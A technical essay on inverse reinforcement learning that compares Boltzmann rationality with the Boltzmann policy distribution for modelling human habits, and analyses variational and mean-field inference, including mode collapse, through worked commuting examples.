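# Approximate inference for distributions over human policies in inverse reinforcement learning

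## Reward inference and models of imperfect choice

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is the problem of inferring what someone wants from a record of what they do. It reverses reinforcement learning, in which a programmer specifies a reward and an algorithm searches for behaviour that maximises it. Researchers use IRL to study animals, to give robots goals that are hard to write by hand, and to infer people's preferences. People make mistakes and have habits, so every such inference depends on a model of how behaviour relates to reward.

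The usual formal setting is the Markov decision process. A state s describes the situation at one moment, and an action a is something the person can do in it. A transition function gives the probability of each next state, which depends on the current state and action and on nothing earlier (this is what "Markov" means). A reward function R(s, a) attaches a number to each action in each state, and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1 makes later rewards count for less. A policy π is a rule that gives, for each state, the probability of each action. Its return J(π) is the total discounted reward that it earns on average:

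J(π) = E[ R(s₀, a₀) + γ R(s₁, a₁) + γ² R(s₂, a₂) + … ]

In an IRL problem, an observer watches someone act and has to infer the reward function R. The observer knows the states and actions, and usually the transitions and discount factor.

*Exploring Hierarchy-Aware Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Cundy and Filan, 2018) describes someone crossing a city who chooses between a taxi and walking because both have worked before, and who never thinks of borrowing a friend's bicycle, although it might be fastest. The state is the traveller's location, the actions are the means of transport, and the reward might be minus one for each minute of travel. An observer who sees her take the taxi and assumes perfect rationality has to conclude that she likes riding in taxis, while one who allows for habit can conclude that she wants to arrive quickly and has overlooked the bicycle.

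Even a complete record of behaviour does not determine the reward. A reward of zero everywhere makes every policy optimal, so it fits any record. Gleave and Toyer (2022), in *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, point out that some of the ambiguity is harmless. For example, doubling every reward never changes the best policy. Other differences between candidate rewards do change the best policy, perhaps only in states that the record never reaches. The behavioural model, which is the observer's assumed link from reward to policy, can also be wrong. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, show that the standard models tolerate some kinds of error, but that even a mildly wrong discount factor or transition function can cause a very large error in the inferred reward.

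### Boltzmann rationality

Boltzmann rationality is a common way to allow for mistakes. It assumes that a person makes each decision independently, and that the probability of a choice rises exponentially with its value. The term is used for two different formulas.

The softmax form works on single actions. Write Q⋆(s, a) for the discounted reward that follows, on average, from taking action a in state s and acting optimally ever after. Then

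π(a | s) = exp(β Q⋆(s, a)) / Σ exp(β Q⋆(s, a′)),

where the sum runs over all actions a′ open to the person in s. The inverse temperature β sets how strongly higher reward raises probability. Suppose the bicycle takes 20 minutes, the taxi 25 and walking 50, at one point a minute. With β = 0.2 the traveller cycles with probability 73%, takes the taxi with probability 27% and walks about twice in a thousand trips. At β = 0 she picks at random, and at β = 1 she cycles more than 99% of the time. (Only the product of β and the reward matters here, so behaviour alone can't tell a careful person with mild preferences from a careless one with strong preferences.) Cundy and Filan also describe a variant in which the action values allow for the person's own future mistakes.

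The trajectory form works on whole sequences of states and actions. A trajectory τ has probability

p(τ) ∝ exp(β Σₜ γᵗ R(sₜ, aₜ)).

The two forms agree for a single decision with known outcomes but differ over several steps. For example, someone at a fork can turn left to a square with two ways on, or right to a street with one way on, and all three routes take equally long. The softmax form gives left and right a probability of one half each. The trajectory form gives each route one third, so left gets two thirds. The trajectory form therefore favours actions that leave many good continuations open. Skalse and Abate suggest that this is plausible in people because a traveller with limited attention may prefer a direct train to a slightly faster journey with connections they could miss.

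When transitions are deterministic, so that each action in a state leads to exactly one next state, the trajectory form matches the behaviour of a single stochastic policy. To prove this for a finite number of steps without discounting, let Zₜ(s) be the sum of exp(β × reward still to come) over all ways of continuing from state s at step t. The policy takes action a at step t with probability exp(β R(s, a)) Zₜ₊₁(s′) / Zₜ(s), where s′ is the state that a leads to. When these probabilities are multiplied along a trajectory, each Z in a numerator cancels the same Z in the next denominator, leaving exp(β × total reward) / Z₀(s₀), which is the trajectory form. Gleave and Toyer prove a version that covers discounting.

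When transitions are random, the trajectory and softmax forms generally no longer match. In Gleave and Toyer's example, a sure path takes two steps to a goal worth 1, while a shortcut reaches the goal half the time and otherwise ends in a state worth −100. Extending the trajectory form to this case means multiplying each trajectory's weight by its transition probabilities. With β = 1 and no discounting, the sure path then has weight e, the successful shortcut e/2, and the failed shortcut almost 0. The shortcut therefore gets a third of the probability and almost always succeeds. No policy can produce this distribution, because the shortcut fails half the time under any policy. The shortcut's average value is −49.5, so the softmax form gives it a probability of about 10⁻²².

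Levine (2018), in *Reinforcement Learning and Control as Probabilistic Inference*, traces the optimism to an implicit assumption that the agent can influence the dynamics as well as its own actions. He corrects this by fixing the transition probabilities at their true values and letting only the policy vary. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) calls the optimism an artefact of exact inference in the model, and the textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) limits the plain exponential formula to deterministic environments. Laidlaw and Dragan (2022), in *The Boltzmann Policy Distribution*, state the match with a single policy for processes with random transitions but don't mention this restriction.

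### What past actions reveal

Suppose now that the observer knows the reward and β, and wants to predict the next action. If a single policy π generates the behaviour, the probability of a history is a product: the probability of the first state, then one factor π(a | s) for each action and one transition factor for each move. Laidlaw and Dragan obtain the prediction by dividing the probability of the history with the next action by the probability of the history without it:

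p(aₜ | s₁, a₁, …, sₜ) = p(s₁, a₁, …, sₜ, aₜ) / p(s₁, a₁, …, sₜ) = π(aₜ | sₜ)

Every earlier factor appears in both the numerator and the denominator and cancels, so past actions carry no information about the next one once the current state is given. Random transitions don't fix this for the trajectory form, because its weight is still a product of one term per step and the past terms cancel in the same way.

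Treating each choice as independent of earlier ones is reasonable for an ideal decision-maker because, as Levine remarks, the optimal action in a Markov system doesn't depend on the past. It works badly for the traveller. If she has taken the taxi ten mornings running, the softmax model with β = 0.2 still puts the chance of a taxi tomorrow at 27%, even though it gave those ten taxi rides a probability of about two in a million. People tend to do the same thing in the same situation, whether from bias, muscle memory or limited effort, and Laidlaw and Dragan cite work in behavioural psychology to support this. Consistent deviation from the best behaviour over time is called systematic suboptimality, and a model that draws a new mistake at every decision can't represent it.

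An observer who doesn't know the reward can learn from the ten taxis. But with Boltzmann rationality as the behavioural model, the observer can learn only about the reward (or β), and so treats the habit as evidence that the person likes taxis.

The alternative is to treat the policy itself as unknown. Laidlaw and Dragan do this with the Boltzmann policy distribution, which gives more weight to whole policies with higher return.

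### Prior, posterior and prediction

Bayesian inference supplies the rule for learning about an unknown policy. The prior p(π) is the observer's distribution over policies before seeing any behaviour. The likelihood p(D | π) is the probability that policy π would produce the observed actions D. The posterior is the updated distribution:

p(π | D) = p(D | π) p(π) / p(D)

To predict the next action, the observer averages over all policies still compatible with the observations, each weighted by its posterior probability. The result is the posterior predictive:

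p(a | s, D) = ∫ π(a | s) p(π | D) dπ

In an example with just two policies, a taxi-rider takes the taxi 90% of the time and a cyclist takes it 10% of the time, and the prior gives the taxi-rider probability 0.2. Before any observation, the predicted chance of a taxi is 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 26%, almost the same as in the softmax model. After one taxi ride, the taxi-rider's posterior probability is 0.18 / 0.26, or 69%, and the predicted chance of another taxi is 65%. After two rides, the predicted chance rises to 86%. Under each policy, choices on different days are independent, so past rides change the prediction only because the observer is uncertain which policy the person follows.

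With two policies, p(D) can be calculated by hand. In general, it is a sum or integral over every policy, and there are far too many to compute it directly. The small taxi-driver grid on which Cundy and Filan test their method has 500 states and six actions, so it has 6⁵⁰⁰ deterministic policies, or about 10³⁸⁹. Stochastic policies form a continuous space of 2,500 dimensions. Bayesian IRL, which puts the prior over reward functions, has a similar problem.

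### Variational inference

Variational inference replaces an intractable distribution p by the closest member q of a simpler family, which an optimiser finds. The usual measure of closeness is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

KL(q‖p) = E_q[ log q(x) − log p(x) ]

Here x can be a policy, a reward function or any other unknown, and E_q is the average over draws from q. The divergence is zero when the two distributions are the same and positive otherwise.

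It seems to require p, which is the thing nobody can compute. Usually, though, p(x) = w(x)/Z, where the weight w(x) is easy to evaluate and only the normaliser Z is hard. For a posterior, w is the prior times the likelihood and Z is p(D), which statisticians call the evidence. Substituting w(x) = Z p(x) gives

ELBO(q) = E_q[ log w(x) − log q(x) ] = log Z − KL(q‖p).

This quantity is the evidence lower bound (ELBO). It never exceeds log Z, and log Z doesn't depend on q, so raising the bound by changing q lowers the divergence by the same amount. *A Frequentist Statistical Introduction to Variational Inference, Autoencoders, and Diffusion Models* (Chen, 2025) derives both the bound and the gap. In the example of the traveller's single taxi ride, the weights are 0.18 and 0.08, so log Z = log 0.26 = −1.35. A q that gives each policy probability one half has an ELBO of −1.43, and the difference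 of 0.08 is its KL divergence from the posterior. For posteriors, *Combining Bayesian Inference and Reinforcement Learning for Agent Decision Making* (Zhou, Kyrki and colleagues, 2025) writes the bound as the expected log-likelihood minus KL(q‖prior). This form shows the trade-off between explaining the observations and staying close to the prior.

KL divergence isn't symmetric, and the direction matters a lot when people have distinct habits. Suppose the observer is nearly sure that the traveller either always takes the taxi or always cycles, but can't tell which. The table compares two candidates for q, one concentrated on the taxi habit and one spread evenly.

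| | Always taxi | Mixes | Always bicycle | KL(q‖p) | KL(p‖q) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target p | 0.495 | 0.01 | 0.495 | 0 | 0 |
| q, one habit | 0.98 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.63 | 1.59 |
| q, even spread | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.91 | 0.36 |

Minimising KL(q‖p) selects the single habit, because that divergence grows when q puts weight where p has almost none, and the even spread puts weight on the traveller who mixes. Minimising KL(p‖q) selects the even spread, because that divergence grows when q gives almost no weight to something likely under p. Minimising KL(q‖p) can therefore put nearly all the weight on one habit and drop another that fits the evidence equally well. Practitioners mostly accept this because KL(q‖p) is easier to compute, needing only draws from q and the weight w, whereas KL(p‖q) needs draws from p. If a simulator can supply draws from p, training a network on them by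 maximum likelihood is equivalent to minimising KL(p‖q).

### Which family, and how often to optimise

"Mean-field" describes the family of distributions that q may come from, while "amortised" means that the optimiser does not run afresh for each person. The terms are therefore not opposites, though they are often presented that way.

A mean-field family treats the components of a distribution as independent, so that q(x₁, …, xₙ) = q₁(x₁) × … × qₙ(xₙ). The choice of components matters, whether they are action probabilities in different states or weights in a reward function. Independence reduces the computation needed for optimisation but discards every relationship among the components. *Introducing Variational Inference in Statistics and Data Science Curriculum* (2023) illustrates this loss with two strongly correlated normal variables. The approximation can also get each variable's own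 distribution wrong. The review *Variational Inference* (2016) notes that the mean-field family can capture any marginal density, but minimising KL(q‖p) doesn't necessarily select the right one. For two standard normal variables with correlation 0.9, the mean-field q that minimises this divergence gives each a variance of 0.19, although the true variance is 1. The family also includes a q with the correct variances, but its divergence is 3.43, compared with 0.83 for the minimiser.

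A mean-field approximation can also shift averages. In an example from *Program Analysis of Probabilistic Programs* (2022), x is standard normal and y, given x, is normal with mean −2x² and variance 1. The true mean of y is −2 and its standard deviation is 3, but the mean-field approximation gives about −0.4 and 1. Richer families of distributions keep some or all of the dependence between variables, but they have more parameters and are harder to optimise.

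Chen's basic scheme gives each observation its own variational parameters and runs a separate optimisation to find them. Amortised inference instead trains one network on many examples to map observations directly to those parameters, so inference for a new person takes one forward pass.

A method can be both mean-field and amortised. Chen describes the usual encoder of a variational autoencoder, a network that summarises data such as images in a few hidden numbers, as an amortised version of the Gaussian mean-field family. The other combinations are also possible. An analyst could fit a normal distribution with all its correlations separately for each person, or train a network to output the correlations.

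Margossian and Blei (2023) prove in *Amortized Variational Inference* that a factorised amortised family is a strict subset of the mean-field family. Separate optimisation could give two people with identical records different factors, but a shared network has to give them the same one. Amortisation in this setting therefore can't achieve a lower KL divergence than the best mean-field solution. It can equal that solution if the network is flexible enough and each unit has its own hidden variable and data, linked to the others only through shared parameters. A population of people, each with their own policy and record, has this structure. A hidden Markov model doesn't, because each hidden variable depends on the one before, and Margossian and Blei show that amortisation can then fall short of the best mean-field solution however much of the data the network receives.

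*A Tutorial on Deep Latent Variable Models of Natural Language* (2018) splits the total error into an approximation gap and an amortisation gap. The approximation gap is the divergence between the true posterior and the best member of the variational family. The amortisation gap is the extra divergence that arises because the network's output falls short of that best member. A richer family reduces the approximation gap. Further optimisation for each person reduces the amortisation gap, but not any error from assuming independence.

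## A repeated choice between two routes, computed exactly

Laidlaw and Dragan introduce their model with a commuter who walks to work every day by one of three routes. Route B is the shortest and has the highest reward, but on each of the first four days the commuter takes route A. An observer who knows the reward and assumes Boltzmann rationality still predicts route B for the fifth day, because past actions cancel out of the prediction. Laidlaw and Dragan instead put a probability distribution over whole policies, the Boltzmann policy distribution:

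p(π) ∝ μ(π) exp(β J(π))

A policy's weight rises exponentially with its return. The base measure μ(π) is the factor that weights policies before accounting for reward. The commuter follows the same policy every day, drawn once from this distribution, so four trips by route A are evidence about which policy it is.

The formula needs a base measure because stochastic policies form a continuous space, where "all policies equally likely" has no single meaning. For example, a distribution that is uniform over the probability of taking route A isn't uniform over the odds of taking it. Laidlaw and Dragan give the action probabilities in each state a Dirichlet distribution, independent of the other states:

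μ(π) ∝ ∏ₛ ∏ₐ π(a | s)^(α − 1)

The concentration α is the same for every action and state. At α = 1, all probability vectors in a state have equal density. Below 1, the density is highest where one action has almost all the probability. Above 1, it is highest where the actions are equally likely.

### The two-route calculation

With one state and two routes, the predictions have an exact formula. The example is invented, and only α = 0.2 comes from Laidlaw and Dragan's experiments.

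Let p be the probability that the commuter takes the slow route A on any given morning, so that p is the whole policy. Treat one commute as the whole decision problem, with reward r for the fast route B and r − Δ for route A. The return is then J = r − Δp. Choose β so that βΔ = 2. The factor exp(βr) is the same for every policy and cancels, which leaves exp(−2p). For two actions the Dirichlet distribution reduces to Beta(0.2, 0.2), so a policy has weight

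w(p) = p^(−0.8) (1 − p)^(−0.8) exp(−2p).

A record of k slow mornings has likelihood pᵏ, and the posterior is proportional to pᵏ w(p). The predicted chance of another slow morning is the posterior mean of p:

P(A next | k) = ∫ pᵏ⁺¹ w(p) dp / ∫ pᵏ w(p) dp,

with both integrals running from 0 to 1. Each can be written with Kummer's function, M(a, b, x) = 1 + (a/b) x + [a(a+1) / b(b+1)] x²/2! + …, and the ratio becomes

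P(A next | k) = (k + 0.2)/(k + 0.4) × M(k + 1.2, k + 1.4, −2) / M(k + 0.2, k + 0.4, −2).

The first factor is the prediction without any reward, and the ratio of Kummer functions corrects it for reward. For k = 0 the result is 0.5 × 0.206/0.509 = 0.20. (Numerical integration also works, but w(p) is infinite at both ends of the range, so a naive grid is inaccurate.)

Under the Boltzmann policy distribution, the predicted chance of route A is 0.20 before any observation, and 0.71, 0.85, 0.91 and 0.93 after one, two, three and four mornings on that route. Boltzmann rationality with the same reward gap predicts 1/(1 + e²) = 0.12 every morning. The probability of taking route A on all four mornings is 11% under the Boltzmann policy distribution and 0.02% under Boltzmann rationality.

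The large jump after the first morning comes from the shape of w(p). Before any observation, 64% of the weight is on policies that take route A on fewer than one morning in ten, and 9% is on policies that take it on more than nine mornings in ten. Policies in the first group rarely produce a slow morning, so one slow morning is strong evidence against them. The second group's share rises to 45% after one slow morning and to 79% after four.

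The model infers habits too readily if the person's mistakes are independent. Someone who takes the slow route on a random 12% of mornings will sometimes do so on the first day, and the model then predicts a 0.71 probability of the slow route on the second. One fast morning lowers this probability to 0.36.

The model also assumes the habit never changes. Its predictions depend only on how many times the commuter has taken each route, because the likelihood is p raised to one count times (1 − p) raised to the other. After four slow mornings followed by four fast ones, the predicted chance of route A is 0.45, the same as if she had alternated. A human observer would probably conclude she had discovered the shorter route. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) lists Laidlaw and Dragan's model among several that hold the human policy fixed over time.

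The comparison with Boltzmann rationality also depends on counting the return over one commute. Over an endless series of commutes with γ = 0.9, every policy's return is ten times larger, and the same β gives exp(−20p). The predicted chance of route A after four slow mornings is then only about 0.22. The softmax prediction stays at 0.12, because it compares two actions today and assumes optimal choices afterwards. A value of β that suits one model may therefore not suit the other, and β has to be recalibrated when the horizon changes.

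### What the concentration does

The table repeats the calculation for other values of α, and for α = 0.2 with the reward term removed.

| Slow mornings observed | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| α approaching 0 | 0.12 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| α = 0.2 | 0.20 | 0.71 | 0.85 | 0.91 | 0.93 |
| α = 1 | 0.34 | 0.54 | 0.66 | 0.74 | 0.79 |
| α = 10 | 0.48 | 0.50 | 0.52 | 0.54 | 0.56 |
| α = 0.2, no reward | 0.50 | 0.86 | 0.92 | 0.94 | 0.95 |
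| Boltzmann rationality | 0.12 | 0.12 | 0.12 | 0.12 | 0.12 |

A smaller α makes the observer learn faster from repetition and makes the first prediction more sensitive to reward. At α = 10, nearly all policies mix the two routes almost evenly and earn almost the same return, so the exponential term weights them almost equally. Raising α therefore makes the modelled person more random, much as lowering β does, and an analyst who fits one has to account for the other.

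As α approaches 0, only the policies "always A" and "always B" remain. Their weights are e⁻² and 1, so the first prediction equals the Boltzmann-rational one. A single observation then identifies the policy, so a commuter who takes A once and B once has probability zero.

In *MDP Planning as Policy Inference*, Tolpin (2026) uses a distribution over deterministic policies, with equal prior weights and β = 1. He interprets its spread as uncertainty about which policy the person prefers, not as human error. He compares this approach with entropy-regularised control, which finds a single stochastic policy that maximises reward plus a bonus for randomness. The two methods agree for a single decision but can differ when a state recurs. In his example, one action ends the task with a reward of 1, and the other gives no reward and returns to the start half the time. A deterministic policy makes the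 same choice on every return to the start, so the two possible policies have total rewards of 1 and 0. The rewarded action therefore has probability e/(1 + e) = 0.73. Entropy-regularised control gives it a probability of only 0.55, because returning to the start brings another choice and another randomness bonus.

Laidlaw and Dragan tested α on recorded play of Overcooked, a game in which two players cook and deliver soup together. Past actions were more informative about later ones at α = 0.2 than at α = 1, and α = 0.2 gave the best predictions of human players in all three kitchens. This supports the assumption that people are consistent, at least in that game and when comparing those two values of α.

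They also removed the reward and predicted from the base measure alone. This reward-free model predicted poorly when "stay", an action that does nothing, was excluded. With "stay" included, it seemed to work about as well as a model trained on human play, largely because it predicted "stay", which made up most of the recorded actions.

In the two-route table, by contrast, removing the reward makes little difference after the first observation. After four slow mornings, the two values are 0.95 and 0.93. A person's past choices in a state soon become a better guide than the reward to what they will do there. The reward matters most in states where the observer has rarely or never seen the person act, and a game like Overcooked has many such states.

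### Options that are nearly the same

The base measure also depends on how the analyst lists the options. Suppose a map lists the slow route twice, once for each side of the street. Nothing about the commuter has changed, but a Dirichlet distribution with α = 0.2 for each of the three entries now gives the slow route an average share of two thirds, up from one half. The first prediction of a slow morning rises from 0.20 to 0.36. Boltzmann rationality has the same weakness, and its prediction rises from 0.12 to 0.21. Setting α = 0.1 for each copy restores the original Dirichlet predictions exactly, but the analyst has to know that the two entries are copies.

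The economist Gerard Debreu raised this duplicates problem for discrete choices in 1960. *LESS is More* (Bobu, Scobee and colleagues, 2020) shows that it also matters for trajectories, because a continuous space of movements always contains many near-copies. The trajectory form gives more probability to the side with more routes, as at the fork with three ways on. If one trajectory passes to the left of an obstacle and three equally good ones pass to the right, the left gets a quarter of the probability.

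Their model, LESS, divides each trajectory's weight by its total similarity to all the available trajectories:

p(τ) ∝ exp(R(τ)) / Σ s(τ, τ′)

Here R(τ) is the trajectory's reward, and the similarity s decreases as the features of τ and τ′ move apart. Three identical trajectories on the right would each have a third of the weight of a single one, so left and right would each have probability one half. In a continuous space, an integral replaces the sum.

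Bobu and colleagues tested this with 80 people recruited online, three of whom failed an attention check. One group chose between a left and a right path on a grid and took the left 47.5% of the time. The other group saw the same grid with two more paths on the right, and 41% of them went left. Based on the first group's preferences, Boltzmann rationality predicted that 23% of the second group would go left, and LESS predicted 47.5%. The group's 37 choices differed significantly from the Boltzmann prediction but not from the LESS prediction. This is decent evidence against counting every path separately, but the sample is too small to show that LESS makes the right correction.

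LESS does not have as clear an advantage in inferring rewards. In simulations, each model recovered the reward better from demonstrations that it had generated itself, so LESS helps only if people choose roughly as it assumes. Bobu and colleagues also had 12 people guide a robot arm through household tasks, and inferred their preferences using different random samples of alternative trajectories. When the task was to keep a coffee mug away from a laptop, LESS gave more consistent results than the Boltzmann model from single demonstrations with samples of up to 100 trajectories, but the difference disappeared with larger samples. With all 12 demonstrations pooled, the Boltzmann model was more consistent. With LESS, the analyst must also choose the features that define similarity.

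Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang (2025), in *Clone-Robust AI Alignment*, find the same problem in reinforcement learning from human feedback, which fits a reward function to people's comparisons of language-model answers. They prove that adding a near-copy of an existing answer can substantially change the reward the standard method learns. Weighting each answer according to its similarity to the others makes the learned reward robust to such copies.

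The difficulty remains when we move from trajectories to policies. In a grid with four moves per cell, if all deterministic policies have equal base weight, about one in a thousand follows a particular five-step route and one in a million follows a particular ten-step route. The same figures hold on average for stochastic policies drawn from Laidlaw and Dragan's base measure, for any α, provided that no route visits a cell twice. The base measure therefore gives more weight to behaviour that requires few specific choices, and each extra step must add log 4, or about 1.4, to βJ to offset this.

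The base measure also leaves out part of the motivation for the model, which is Laidlaw and Dragan's argument that people take similar actions in similar states. The measure is a product of independent Dirichlet distributions, so any connection between two states has to come from the return.

### Letting β vary by state

Another fix keeps Boltzmann rationality but replaces the single β with a function β(s), so a person can be careful in some states and erratic in others. Lerner (2024), in *Boltzmann State-Dependent Rationality*, argues for making β depend on the state because the state is often the best available sign that a situation is noisy or unfamiliar, and because the computation stays manageable.

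Beliaev, Shih and colleagues (2022), in *Imitation Learning by Estimating Expertise of Demonstrators*, fit a related model to recorded behaviour. Each demonstrator i has an expertise ρᵢ(s) between 0 and 1 in each state, and acts according to

πᵢ(a | s) = ρᵢ(s) π⋆(a | s) + (1 − ρᵢ(s)) / n,

where π⋆ is the optimal policy and n the number of actions. A network describes each state by the skills it requires, and each demonstrator has a vector of aptitudes for those skills. The method learns the optimal policy and the expertise levels together, from actions labelled with the demonstrator's identity. It beat competing methods in 21 of 23 settings, which included robot control and chess endgames, with an average gain of 7% in final reward.

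However, neither the softmax model with β(s) nor Beliaev and colleagues' mixture can represent the commuter's habit. Under the softmax model, route A has probability 1/(1 + exp(β(s)Δ)), which never exceeds one half unless β(s) is negative. Under the mixture, it has probability (1 − ρ)/2, which is also at most one half. After four slow mornings, an observer who fits either model can only conclude that she picks at random, and so predicts route A with probability 0.5. Once β(s) is fixed, her actions are again independent given the state, so the observer can learn where she makes mistakes but not that she keeps making the same one.

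Lerner's own formula avoids the limit of one half because it applies β(s) to the cost of every state along a trajectory. A β near zero along route A removes most of that route's cost and can make it the more likely choice. But β(s) then works like a second reward function. As Lerner acknowledges, one person's data can't separate β from the reward, so he assumes several people who share a reward and differ in β. His evidence is also very limited. The model recovered its own parameters in a small gridworld, but he didn't run the planned tests on human data, which included a comparison with the Boltzmann policy distribution.

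*The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* (2022) gives a reason to keep β. It finds that a noisy model with a learned β can approximate many known systematic biases well enough to improve reward inference, and that overestimating β is especially harmful. This is compatible with the commuter example, because an observer who wants to know the reward may only need to avoid reading too much into the commuter's mistakes, while predicting her next trip requires knowing which mistake she makes. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) points out that learning β also requires a known reward to calibrate against.

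### Beyond one state

The two-route calculation is easy because the policy is a single number and the return is linear in it. In general, a policy has a probability vector for each state, and even the small taxi-driver grid has far too many policies to enumerate.

The number of states alone wouldn't rule out an exact answer. The return can be written as

J(π) = Σₛ d(s) Σₐ π(a | s) R(s, a),

where d(s) is the expected discounted number of visits to state s. If d(s) were the same for every policy, the return would be a sum with one term per state, and exp(βJ) would be a product. The base measure and the likelihood are already products over states, so an observer could then solve each state separately, as in the commuter example.

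But d(s) depends on the policy. The effect of the commuter's choice of bridge on the return depends on how often she walks to the river, which depends on her choices at earlier corners. The return therefore couples the action probabilities in different states. Under this base measure, an observer who knows the reward can learn about her behaviour at one corner from her behaviour at another only through this coupling. Laidlaw and Dragan use a neural network to approximate the full distribution. A simpler approximation treats the states as independent and ignores the coupling.

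## Two linked choices under a mean-field approximation

A mean-field approximation over states gives each state a separate distribution, so an observer who uses it can't learn about behaviour in one state from behaviour in another. The invented example below shows this with two choices and can be checked by hand.

A commuter cycles to the station every morning and leaves her bicycle on the left or right side of the building. In the evening she leaves by the left or right exit. She can't see the bicycle from the platform, so she chooses the exit by habit. If the two choices match, she finds the bicycle at once and the return is 1; otherwise it is 0. Her policy is deterministic (the limit of small α), so there are four possible policies, all with equal base weight.

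Write s₁ = 1 if she goes left in the morning and s₁ = −1 if she goes right, and define s₂ in the same way for the evening. The return is J = (1 + s₁s₂)/2, and the Boltzmann policy distribution is

p(s₁, s₂) = exp(βJ) / Z, with Z = 2e^β + 2.

The choices match with probability e^β/(e^β + 1). At β = 2 this is 0.88, so "both left" and "both right" have probability 0.44 each, and the two mismatched policies have 0.06 each. Seeing her go left in the morning raises the observer's probability for the left exit from one half to 0.88.

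### The mean-field solution

Let m₁ be the probability of left minus the probability of right in the morning, and m₂ the same difference in the evening. Under a product distribution q, the average of s₁s₂ is m₁m₂. The ELBO is the average of βJ plus the entropy of q, which measures how spread out q is:

ELBO = β(1 + m₁m₂)/2 + h(m₁) + h(m₂)

Here h(m) is the entropy of a single choice that goes left with probability (1 + m)/2. Its derivative is −artanh(m), so setting the derivatives of the ELBO to zero gives

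m₁ = tanh(βm₂/2) and m₂ = tanh(βm₁/2).

Because tanh is increasing, m₁ > m₂ would imply m₂ > m₁, so m₁ and m₂ must be equal and the equations reduce to m = tanh(βm/2). *Mixture Representations for Inference and Learning in Boltzmann Machines* (Lawrence, Bishop and Jordan, 2013) gives the general version for networks of many two-valued variables, where each variable's m is the tanh of a weighted sum of the others' m values.

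At β = 2 the only solution is m = 0, so mean-field gives each choice the correct probability of one half. But it still gives the left exit a probability of 0.50 after the commuter has gone left in the morning. Log Z is 2.820 and the ELBO is 1 + 2 log 2 = 2.386, so the KL divergence from q to p is 0.43 nats (a nat is the unit of information based on natural logarithms).

This error arises when the observer fits q before seeing any behaviour and then conditions q on the morning's choice. An observer who updates the weights after the morning and then refits q to them gets 0.88, because only the evening choice is still uncertain and a product distribution can represent one uncertain choice exactly. However, refitting takes a new optimisation after each observation. It also stops being exact with three or more linked choices, because the unobserved choices remain linked to each other.

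### The threshold at β = 2

For small m, the entropy h(m) is approximately log 2 − m²/2. Setting m₁ = m₂ = m in the ELBO gives

ELBO ≈ β/2 + 2 log 2 + (β/2 − 1)m².

Leaning both choices the same way by m adds βm²/2 to the reward term and lowers the entropy by m². The entropy loss is larger when β is below 2, so the best m is zero. Once β exceeds 2, the reward gain is larger and the best solution leans to one side, slightly at first and then strongly as β rises.

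| β | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact chance of left exit, before any observation | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Exact chance of left exit, after left in the morning | 0.73 | 0.88 | 0.95 | 0.98 |
| Mean-field chance of left exit, before or after | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.93 or 0.07 | 0.98 or 0.02 |
| Mean-field m | 0 | 0 | ±0.86 | ±0.96 |
| KL gap of mean-field, in nats | 0.120 | 0.434 | 0.625 | 0.672 |

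At β = 4, the exact distribution gives each convention a probability of 0.49. The mean-field approximation has two equally good solutions, each with 96% of its weight on one convention. The solution weighted towards the left gives "both right" a probability of about 0.0005, roughly a thousand times too low. Researchers call it mode collapse when q concentrates on one peak, or mode, of the target and nearly ignores another.

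In the exact distribution, the link between the choices strengthens smoothly as β rises, and the chance of left at each point stays at one half. The threshold at β = 2 is therefore an artifact of the approximation. An analyst who fits β by comparing mean-field predictions with behaviour could wrongly attribute the lean to the person.

The threshold also depends on how many choices are linked. *Wasserstein Contraction of Coordinate Ascent Variational Inference* (2026) covers the Ising model, a physics model of interacting two-valued variables. The commuter example is equivalent to this model. The paper's condition for fast convergence to a single solution is that the largest eigenvalue of the matrix of interaction strengths is below 1. With two choices, that eigenvalue is β/2, which gives the threshold of 2. With n choices and one unit of return for every matching pair, it is (n − 1)β/2, so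 the threshold falls to β = 0.2 with 11 choices. A value of β that is harmless for two choices can therefore cause collapse when a habit links choices across many states.

### How the starting point selects a convention

The usual way to fit a mean-field approximation is coordinate ascent, which updates one factor at a time while holding the others fixed. Suppose β = 4 and the algorithm starts with a 0.55 chance of left in the evening. Updating the morning and evening factors in turn gives a chance of left of 0.60, then 0.69, 0.82, 0.93, 0.97 and 0.98. Starting from 0.45 gives the same sequence of chances for right.

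Plummer, Pati and Bhattacharya (2020), in *Dynamics of coordinate ascent variational inference*, prove that this happens in general for two linked variables. Their interaction strength is β/2 in our notation, so their threshold of 1 is again β = 2. Up to the threshold, every starting point leads to m = 0. Above it, m = 0 is still a solution but an unstable one, and the starting value of the factor updated second determines which of the other two solutions the algorithm reaches. They also find that updating both factors at once, which practitioners do to save time, can fail to converge. If the factors start on opposite sides, every update moves each factor to the side the other was on, so they swap sides forever.

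When the conventions are symmetric, both solutions have the same ELBO, so restarting the algorithm can't settle which is right. If the left side is slightly more convenient, so that "both left" returns 1 and "both right" returns 0.9, their exact probabilities at β = 4 are 0.59 and 0.39. The best mean-field solution goes left with probability 0.98 at each point, so it gives "both right" a probability of only 0.0004, although 39% of such commuters would have that habit. Coordinate ascent can also get stuck on the less likely convention, which happens here if the initial probability of going left in the evening is below 0.44.

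Annealing is a common remedy for bad starting points. The analyst starts with a low β, where there is one solution, and raises it gradually. For the unequal conventions, this leads to the left-hand solution, which is the better of the two. The result still misses the right-hand habit, because no product distribution represents both habits well. *Annealing in variational inference mitigates mode collapse* (2026) studies the more favourable case, in which the variational family can represent both modes but the optimiser may miss one.

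### Why minimising KL(q‖p) selects one mode

The even solution, m = 0, covers both conventions, but because its choices are independent, it also gives the two mismatched policies a combined probability of one half. Their exact combined probability at β = 4 is 0.018. As a result, the divergence of the even solution is log cosh(β/2), which is 1.33 at β = 4 and grows roughly in proportion to β. Leaving out one of two equal conventions adds at most log 2, or 0.69 nats, to the divergence, however large β is. For large β, the collapsed solution therefore has a much lower divergence than the even one.

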